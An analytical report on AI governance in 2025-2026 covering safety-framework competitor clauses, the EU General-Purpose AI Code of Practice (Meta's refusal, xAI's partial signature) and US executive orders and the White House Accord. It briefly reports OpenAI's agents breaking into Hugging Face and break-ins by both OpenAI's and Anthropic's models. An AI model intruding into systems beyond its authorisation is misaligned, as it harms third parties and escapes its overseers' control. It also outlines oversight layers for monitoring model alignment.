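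But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and competitors could still affect that decision. The company's risk assessments may draw on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models. The lowest tier for cyberattacks includes models that offer no more help than publicly available resources. If an outside developer publishes the weights of a capable hacking model, that model arguably becomes such a resource, and more of OpenAI's models could fit the lowest tier. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons uses the fixed 2021 baseline, so the same argument wouldn't work there.

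California's law requires a large developer that materially changes its published framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A company could still loosen its rules in response to a competitor, but it would leave a dated record that others could compare with what the competitor had done.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, since the company promised to acknowledge any adjustment made under it. It is weaker evidence about companies that did not promise an announcement, and no evidence about whether a company quietly decided never to adopt a safeguard. A developer can also respond to competition without invoking a clause, such as by shortening its tests or deciding that a borderline model falls below a threshold.

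OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its safety process in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that stronger safeguards were needed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a slower process in which the company pauses internal training or holds back models, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this delays releases.

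OpenAI tightened its rules after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Over those months, at least, the accident seems to have affected its safeguards more than any competitor's lack of safeguards did. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to reassure the public after the break-in. But a company looking for an excuse to loosen its safeguards would have been unlikely to announce that it was delaying its most advanced model.

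The incentive to loosen safety rules may grow because the new safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If that means 20% more computing for the same work, a competitor without the monitoring needs about 17% less computing than OpenAI. That difference could draw customers away from a signatory.

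OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the competitor clause could change. The company could remove the clause, add a time limit, or let an outside party judge whether a competitor had triggered it. If it kept the clause but required much stronger evidence, it would be applying the AI Office's position worldwide. That would be influence by a regulator, though, and little evidence of influence by non-signatories.

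Under the written clauses, a non-signatory could lead a signatory to loosen its safeguards without asking it to. To show that this had happened, a researcher would need a dated change to a safeguard, made after the non-signatory released a comparable model, and some evidence that the signatory was reacting to that release. The best evidence would be an internal memo or a public acknowledgement naming the competitor. Several companies loosening their policies in the same year would be much weaker evidence, because companies also copy one another and face the same technical problems.

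### Matching a stricter promise

Companies can also respond to one another by doing more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the essay and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

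The essay divides its proposals much as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does. A company that embeds evaluators gives up some secrecy and convenience but doesn't have to slow down, so it can act before its competitors do. Coordinating the pace of development works only if competitors take part, and Anthropic made no unilateral promise about its pace. If this is typical, developers will match one another more readily on measures that reveal what they are doing than on measures that slow them down.

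The four clauses let a company do less when a rival does less, but none obliges it to do more when a rival does more, so OpenAI didn't have to match the pledge. It probably did so because, after the break-ins by both companies' models, it would have been awkward to explain why only Anthropic was letting evaluators in.

Both companies have signed most of the agreements, so neither is an outsider changing the terms, but a non-signatory could use the same method. It could adopt a stricter measure of its own, announce it, and leave the signatories to explain why they do less. Outsiders would have to be able to see and compare the measure. Following through would also help, because signatories can easily match a pledge with another pledge, and the evaluators matter only once they have access to the models.

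OpenAI has also proposed international standards that could make competitor clauses less necessary. In a September 2026 post described in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company called for agreed baselines for how rigorous safeguards must be. It argued that the standards would help solve collective action problems, in which each company would accept a limit if the others did but none wants to go first. It wanted discussions of the standards to cover both open and closed models.

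If every developer had to meet such a baseline, signatories could no longer cite a rival without safeguards as a reason to relax their own below that level. OpenAI would also benefit commercially, since the rule would impose costs on competitors that now avoid them. Open-weight developers would have particular reason to object, because they can't monitor how people use a model once its weights are public. They would find a baseline that assumes such monitoring much harder to meet than OpenAI would, so they would have a strong interest in who writes it.

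## The EU Code of Practice: Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, so it had good reason to care who wrote Europe's standards for general-purpose AI. It was invited to the workshops where the EU Code's drafters met model providers. It publicly criticised a draft in February 2025 and refused to sign the final text that July. Because the drafts are public and some companies' lobbying papers have leaked, outsiders can compare what a refuser wanted with what it got better here than in any other AI case.

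### Who wrote the Code

The European AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. It chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the field. They chaired or co-chaired four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, and three on models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the most advanced models.

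A consultation that closed in September 2024 drew 427 submissions. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, just under four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third. The final text was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July.

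The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 354 survey responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. It credits this feedback with "substantial changes", but it is harder to find out whose comments mattered most.

### Who could talk to the drafters

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, describes workshops with the chairs that only model providers could attend. Fifteen US companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organisations, such as rights groups, universities and smaller businesses, had to rely on working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, other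 participants voted on them, and the audience could not unmute themselves to argue.

Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

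European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, denying any "structural favouring" and saying that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is difficult to reconcile with the drafts, in which the chairs themselves list provider workshops as part of the process. A better defence would have been that providers have to apply the Code and that the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that one could see the arrangement as a compromise for that reason.

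Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relies partly on anonymous insiders, so its claims warrant some caution. Its report shows that the consultants who helped the AI Office sort comments had business ties to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but it traces no change in the text to them. The leaked lobbying papers are better evidence, because anyone can compare the passages the report quotes with the next draft.

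Access seems to have narrowed further near the end. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had retired from a senior Commission post that year. The paper does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Meta was one of them. Companies that later signed also had access to the workshops, so privileged access alone cannot explain a concession to Meta in particular.

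### What Meta objected to

Meta's known objections before publication were broad:

- In a confidential paper on the second draft, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, it complained of "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU".
- On 4 February 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025).
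- In the same speech he complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models.

The test of influence first requires a stated demand, which these statements only partly provide. Meta clearly wanted the code to require less, but none of the quoted passages names a clause it wanted removed. Meta's full paper may have been more specific.

It is also unclear whether Meta was bargaining. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly. Nemitz and Oueslati write that it simply announced in February that it would not sign. The drafters would have had reason to make concessions only if the refusal was conditional, because only then could changing the text win Meta's signature. Nemitz and Oueslati suspect that US companies were also using the threat to show support for the Trump administration, which opposed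 European digital regulation. If that was Meta's main motive, no change to the Code would have persuaded it to sign.

The open-source complaint is the easiest to check, and Meta cannot take credit for the relief the drafts offered. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published seven weeks before Kaplan's speech, already exempted most free and open-source models from the transparency section. It also acknowledged that commitments might need adapting for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers have different tools for reducing risk. The third draft kept both passages with little change.

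### Four provisions from draft to final text

Other lobbying papers contained more specific demands than Meta's public statements did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Germany's parliamentary lobby register contains another, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the second draft. Readers can use these demands to follow four provisions through the drafts.

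The first is the list of risks that developers must look for. In the second draft, the drafters split it into systemic risks, which every developer of an advanced model had to assess, and a weaker category of additional risks to consider. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was in the compulsory category. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make it optional, and in the third draft they did. A developer would then have to examine it only if it judged the risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

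*EU's general purpose AI code*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, relays the drafters' own reason for leaving fundamental rights off the fixed list of systemic risks. They said a model's developer cannot know all its later uses, so the companies that build products on it should answer for applications that infringe human rights. The final text, a compromise that followed protests from human rights groups, kept fundamental rights off the fixed list but also requires developers to draw up their own list of risks that could stem from the model, taking a broad set of factors into account.

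Companies lobbied hardest over copyright. The second draft required them to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from third parties. Google and Microsoft argued that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The paper in the German register asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts", and the third draft changed the duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final text dropped the duty. EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, counts five copyright measures in the final Code, one fewer than in the third draft, and none covers third-party datasets.

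The drafters gave way on only some of the copyright terms. Between the second and third drafts, they replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final chapter is stricter than the third draft. Companies that sign it commit to using proportionate technical safeguards against such output and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms of service.

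Companies got much less on outside evaluation. The second draft had a separate commitment on external risk assessment. The industry paper argued that mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the AI Act's approach and could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The final Code still requires independent external evaluators to test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.

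The fourth provision was key performance indicators for checking whether a company had kept each commitment. The industry paper argued that these would create perverse incentives and distract from safety. In the third draft, the experts dropped the indicators, sharpened the reporting duties instead, and told readers not to expect the indicators to return. The experts had described them from the start as preliminary and open to revision, so they may have been easy to persuade.

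| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Known to have asked for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional in most cases | Not on the fixed list, but companies must look for further risks | Google, Microsoft |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | No measure | Google, Microsoft, the unnamed industry paper |
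| Outside evaluation | Required | Kept | Required, with exceptions | The unnamed industry paper |
| Performance indicators | Included as examples | Dropped | None | The unnamed industry paper |

### How much of this was Meta's doing

Meta is missing from the table's last column because no public document ties it to these requests. It may well have made them, and may even have contributed to the unnamed paper. But Google and Microsoft, which are known to have made two of the requests, both signed the Code. So, on the third part of the test, future signatories wanted the same changes, and the drafters could have made them without considering Meta.

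The timing also does little to support Meta's claim. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 January 2025, nearly three weeks before Kaplan's speech, although provider workshops gave companies more chances to argue their case. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, also publicly criticised the Code in the month of Kaplan's speech, calling it a "step in the wrong direction".

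The clearest official response to the February criticism came about a week later at the Paris AI summit, where Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Corporate Europe Observatory links her promise to the complaints from Meta and Google. The promise applied to the Code as a whole, and it also fitted the Commission's existing policy. Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission had made competitiveness a priority and had already abandoned a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

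Pressure from the US government is another possible explanation. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could kill the technology, and that month the administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined US tech companies. The US Mission to the EU later wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. News of the letter emerged in late April, after the third draft, so it may better explain changes in the final text than changes in that draft.

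Meta may still have had some influence on the Code's terms. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had made Big Tech's signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies dilute it by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission aimed to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". A convener with that aim, like the one in the earlier worked example that cares more about the number of signatories than about strictness, has to worry about each large company that hesitates. Meta's open hostility could have made Google's milder doubts more believable.

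By that logic, though, the companies with the most influence were those that seemed persuadable. In Hirschman's account, managers listen to people who could leave but have not yet done so. Google in early 2025 fits that description better than Meta, especially if Meta had already decided not to sign.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had fought for a stricter Code and also saw concessions to providers as a group. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes him as saying that "Model providers obtained important concessions" and therefore had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He also claimed that he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft, so the last round of drafting did not only weaken the Code.

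### The refusal of July 2025

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The published extracts do not specify which measures he meant. Companies had already complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, which suggests that the concessions made since December had not satisfied Meta, or that its objection had never really depended on them.

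Kaplan also cited European companies' objections, which made the refusal look less like one American company's dispute with the EU. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* quotes the part of his post that mentions a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and SAP, asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

The Commission did not reopen the text. EU officials warned that companies that did not sign might face greater scrutiny, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU's AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025). The Commission published guidance on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on the same day as Kaplan's post. It could hardly have written the guidance in response to the post, so the timing is not evidence of a concession.

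Other leading developers did not follow Meta. OpenAI had said the week before that it would sign. On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company would probably sign too, and welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*). Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. If Meta hoped to start a boycott that would force the Commission to renegotiate, it had failed within two weeks.

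### What refusing costs

The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code, so the main drawback of refusing is that Meta must prove compliance another way. Nemitz and Oueslati expect that a company would need extensive effort to show that its own measures work as well as the Code's.

The effect of Meta's refusal depends on how much of the code Meta would have followed anyway. The effect on documentation may be small, since two of Meta's models matched the best from Google and OpenAI in the German benchmark described earlier. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because the AI Office has to decide what counts as an equally good alternative, and it has not publicly accepted or rejected one from Meta.

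The maximum fine is the same whether or not a company signs the code. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives it as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with revenue above €500 million, and Meta's revenue is many times that.

Nemitz and Oueslati also predict that US courts will treat the Code as a standard of reasonable care, so a company that ignored it could face punitive damages after an accident. This seems speculative, because a US judge would have no obligation to treat a voluntary European code as the standard, and a company that took equivalent precautions without signing would have a decent defense. Even so, a cautious legal department might count the risk as a reason to sign.

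Bargaining models predict that refusing to sign would give Meta little leverage over the terms, because the law would bind it whether or not it signed. The outcome so far fits that prediction. The Commission lost a prominent signature but kept its legal authority over Meta's models, and the companies that signed did not have to fear that Meta had escaped regulation.

### xAI signs one chapter

Elon Musk's company xAI said on 31 July 2025 that it supported AI safety and would sign only the code's Safety and Security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company as saying that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach".

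By number of commitments, xAI accepted most of the Code. In the third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments concerned models with systemic risk, and the other two, on documentation and copyright, applied to every provider. xAI agreed to the systemic-risk part, which places the most demands on advanced developers, and refused the other two parts. Its statement also conflated the Code with the AI Act. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, so the Code's drafters may not have been able to change some of what xAI disliked.

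By signing one chapter, xAI got less legal certainty than a full signatory has and more than Meta has.

Letting companies sign individual chapters changes what a convener can get them to accept. Suppose a company values the legal certainty from the safety chapter at 3 and from the transparency chapter at 1, and puts the burden of the copyright chapter at 5. It would refuse the Code as a package, since 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, but would sign the safety and transparency chapters if it could choose. A second company differs only in putting the copyright burden at 2. It would sign the whole package for a net gain of 2, but given the choice it would sign only the safety and transparency chapters, for a gain of 4. Allowing the choice therefore gets the convener a partial signature from the first company, but at the expense of the second company's copyright commitment.

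xAI is the only company that the European Commission lists as having signed only one chapter. Google and Microsoft had also fought the copyright measures, but they signed the whole code. They may have expected that proving compliance separately would be more work than following the copyright chapter. They had also won some of what they wanted during the drafting, which made it easier to accept the rest.

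The convener also learns more from a partial signature than from a complete refusal. The AI Office knows that xAI's objection lies outside the safety chapter, so in a revision it could look for a copyright measure that xAI would accept without changing the safety terms. Officials can learn much less about what to revise from Meta's general complaint about legal uncertainty and scope.

However, xAI's case is weak evidence of influence. The company made its known demand after the text was final, and there is no sign that the AI Office has loosened the copyright chapter since. xAI was able to avoid commitments it disliked, but the terms for other companies did not change.

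### The campaign for a delay

Some companies wanted to postpone the law itself, which would have made the Code less urgent. Most of the large European businesses behind the "Stop the Clock" letter don't train frontier models. Mistral, which later signed the Code, was among the European AI companies that asked for a two-year delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, so every provider had time to prepare, whether or not it had signed.

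The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Office still gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

The Omnibus did not lead to a new Code either, and in September 2026 the European Commission was still offering companies the text of 10 July 2025. Industry got much of the delay it had asked for, but Meta was only one of the participants in that campaign, and the duties Meta had refused to meet through the Code stayed in force.

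### The first requests for information

An article on the legal website Mondaq dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 29 August 2026. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, which supports the earlier date given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers.

One set of requests, on safety, covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

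The number of recipients is slightly uncertain. Euractiv and Mondaq put the copyright requests alone at more than 30, but TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that in October Virkkunen spoke of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Her figures add up to roughly 30, so the figure of more than 30 may have been the total for both sets.

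Virkkunen named no recipients at first. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some unnamed Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, so signing evidently doesn't protect a company from formal questions, at least after break-ins like those by their models.

It is not publicly known whether Meta received a request. Meta, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. No one in these reports has named xAI as a recipient either. The warning that companies outside the Code would face more scrutiny therefore remains untested. Virkkunen said the AI Office had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Signatories have more opportunities for such dialogue through the Taskforce, but Meta could have talked to officials too.

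The substance of the requests did not favour Meta's position. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". On this reading, a company that refused the Code still has to meet a standard modelled on it, including the chapters that xAI turned down. The AI Office also sent recipients guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, although industry had fought mandatory outside assessment since the second draft.

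### Did refusing gain Meta anything?

In September 2026 the European Commission still listed xAI as a signatory to only one chapter, and it did not list Meta. The number of full signatories had fallen from 28 in April to 21, because eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and one had joined. The Commission gave no reason on the page. All the large developers that had signed were still listed.

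*Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta did join many other companies that summer in signing a different European code, a voluntary one on labelling AI-generated content. De Biase concludes that Meta, which had opposed European rules on ideological grounds, was evidently persuaded that this scheme was sensible. That may be so, or Meta may have signed because it objected to less in this code. Either way, the decision suggests that Meta judges European codes one by one, which makes it less likely that its 2025 refusal was purely a political gesture.

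Fairly strong evidence suggests that Meta's refusal did not change the Code's terms. The text has stayed the same since July 2025, enforcement has begun on schedule, and the AI Office treats the Code's chapters as the standard for companies outside it. Meta may have gained something else, such as freedom to design its own compliance or goodwill in Washington, but neither would change the terms for any company.

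The other reading is that Meta influenced the code before refusing, while its signature still seemed possible. Parts of the text weakened in the months when Meta was threatening not to sign, and the Commission badly wanted signatures. But the best-documented requests came from Google and Microsoft, and it is hard to identify a provision that would have been stricter without Meta's objections. A modest version of this reading is plausible, in which several large developers made the Commission nervous and Meta was the most vocal. Minutes of the provider workshops would help show how much Meta added to the pressure, but other participants never received them, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources.

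The AI Office's first review of the Code, due by about July 2027, should offer a clearer test of Meta's influence. The existing text is fixed and public, so if Meta says before the review begins which measures it wants changed, anyone can check whether the AI Office changes them and whether Google and Microsoft asked for the same changes.

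## The United States in 2026: a withdrawn order, testing agreements and the White House Accord

When Meta refused to sign the EU Code, the European Commission still had a law that bound the company. American officials had no comparable law in 2026, so a developer that disliked their plans could try to stop the plans altogether. Most accounts of that year's negotiations come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and Elon Musk and Meta deny the best-known account.

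### The order that Trump did not sign

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration drafted an executive order on the security of advanced AI, partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software security flaws. The White House shared a draft with private-sector representatives late on Tuesday 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign the order on Thursday. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before its start, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

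Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft in full. Most of it told federal agencies to defend their own computers and hire more cybersecurity staff. The part about developers gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

- They had to create a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
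- They had to design a voluntary framework for those models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

All of this was voluntary for developers. A clause in the draft ruled out using it to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, identifies a single mandatory provision, which directed the attorney general to enforce computer-crime law against people who use AI to break into computers. That provision created no new offence, because the laws it cited already applied.

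In the draft, the 90 days ended when the developer gave the model to its trusted partners, although news reports often described the period as a review before public release. The public might therefore have waited longer than 90 days. Ninety days was also a maximum, so a developer could have offered the government two weeks, or nothing, without breaking any rule. The maximum still mattered, because officials who may ask for 90 days will probably ask for most of them, and a developer that agrees will release its model later than a competitor that doesn't.

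### Three reported phone calls

Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Its unnamed sources said the three succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted faster AI development. One of these sources said OpenAI supported the order.

The evidence is strongest for Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* relays reports by the Washington Post and Politico that three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he had signalled he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to object that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff, according to an unnamed senior White House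 official cited by Politico. The council's director, Kevin Hassett, may have made Sacks's objection easier to believe. Görgen notes that three weeks earlier Hassett had publicly compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

The evidence is weaker for Musk and Zuckerberg. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report carried by Gulf News, quotes Musk's reply that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Musk added that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. Both denials cover only conversations with the president. Employees who had seen the draft on Tuesday could have lobbied other officials, but nothing shows that they did.

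Trump may have needed little persuading, since he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Politico, cited by Gizmodo, also reported another explanation: several chief executives could not reach Washington in time for the ceremony and would have sent more junior colleagues.

Of the three reported callers, only Zuckerberg led a large AI developer that had no testing agreement with the government. Musk's xAI had signed one on 5 May, 16 days before the planned ceremony, and Sacks was not running an AI developer.

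### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed a replacement order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the earlier draft in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. The draft had required agencies to consult only the director of NIST, while the signed order required them to consult the commerce secretary through the director. The clause against compulsory licensing was identical, and the NSA's director still decided which models were covered.

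Some companies had pushed for a limit of 14 days, according to reports by The Information and other outlets that Gulf News relays. The limit fell from 90 days in the first draft to 30, almost four-fifths of the way to what these companies wanted. This satisfies the second part of the test of influence unusually well. It is harder to say whose influence it was, because the reports do not name the companies and none of them is known to have made the demand publicly.

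Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays an Axios source's claim that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, secured the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the language against licensing. The last two were already in the May draft, so Sacks can't have won them by stopping the ceremony, though he may have helped to get them into the draft. The article's headline also says that lobbying by Musk and Zuckerberg cut the period to 30 days, but that claim rests on the disputed phone calls.

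There was also a practical reason to shorten the period. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If the government had reviewed each one for 90 days, it would have had about six under review at a time, compared with about two if each review had lasted 30 days. Officials who doubted that they had the staff for six reviews could have cut the period without pressure from companies.

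BGR's managing director, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document and the fear remained that it would one day become compulsory. He seems right about the text, but the concession on timing was large, since a developer that cooperates fully now waits at most one month before it can go to its partners, when it might have waited three.

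If companies did win the shorter period, they won it by lobbying the convener. They could not have won it by refusing to take part, because there was not yet a framework to join. Companies that planned to join had as much reason to want 30 days as those that planned to stay out.

### Meta and the testing agreements

Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued that if the order were stopped, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms it settled case by case. The testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could already differ between companies, since each developer makes its own. The May 2026 agreements let the government test models in classified environments before release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

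After Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* overlooked Meta and concluded that every major American developer of frontier models was taking part. Meta had launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April. The request that the administration emailed to Meta in June was confidential, and the New York Times learned of it from four people, The Straits Times reported.

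Meta's spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company hoped to "sign the agreement soon", according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. He did not name the details that Meta was still working through. It is unclear whether Meta later signed, and so whether it got different terms. Its later appearances at the White House do not show that it signed, because a company could attend a meeting or sign the Accord without a testing agreement.

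If Meta did sign, it may have got its own terms without affecting anyone else's, as in the agreements Gilligan described. Any special treatment of Meta would also be hard to distinguish from CAISI's revision of the older agreements, since Meta would probably not have received the 2024 terms anyway.

Meta faced no visible consequences for staying out of the tests beyond the emails and the publicity. But Anthropic's experience showed that a dispute with the administration could have more serious consequences. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The administration responded by designating it a supply chain risk, as Gizmodo recounts. In June, officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company blocked everyone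 to be sure of complying. The testing agreement Anthropic had held since 2024 did not protect it. Meta therefore had some reason to stay on good terms with officials, for fear of retaliation, but less reason to think that signing an agreement would be enough to protect it.

Meta could also influence the wider framework before committing to anything. The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design it, and officials discussed a draft with companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. Nolan also names Google. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders would have no way to find out if Meta asked for a change that day and got it. The May draft, by contrast, leaked,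 so outsiders could compare it with the text Trump signed.

### How Zuckerberg's draft became the Accord

In September, Zuckerberg reportedly wrote an agreement himself. Stan relays two accounts of how the White House Accord on Super Intelligence came about, both from unnamed sources. Semafor relied on one source and two others who confirmed the story, and Politico relied on five.

According to Semafor, the idea for the Accord came from a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect,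 and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The dinner was the week before the lunch, so the Accord went from first idea to signing in about a week.

These accounts are better supported than the story of the phone calls in May. Two newsrooms reported much the same thing, and Meta, which had quickly denied the earlier story, declined to comment to Politico. But without Zuckerberg's first draft, outsiders cannot tell what Huang and the officials added or removed.

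### What the Accord asks for

The four layers of control in the Accord, as Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, are as follows:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developer intends), both in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
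2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

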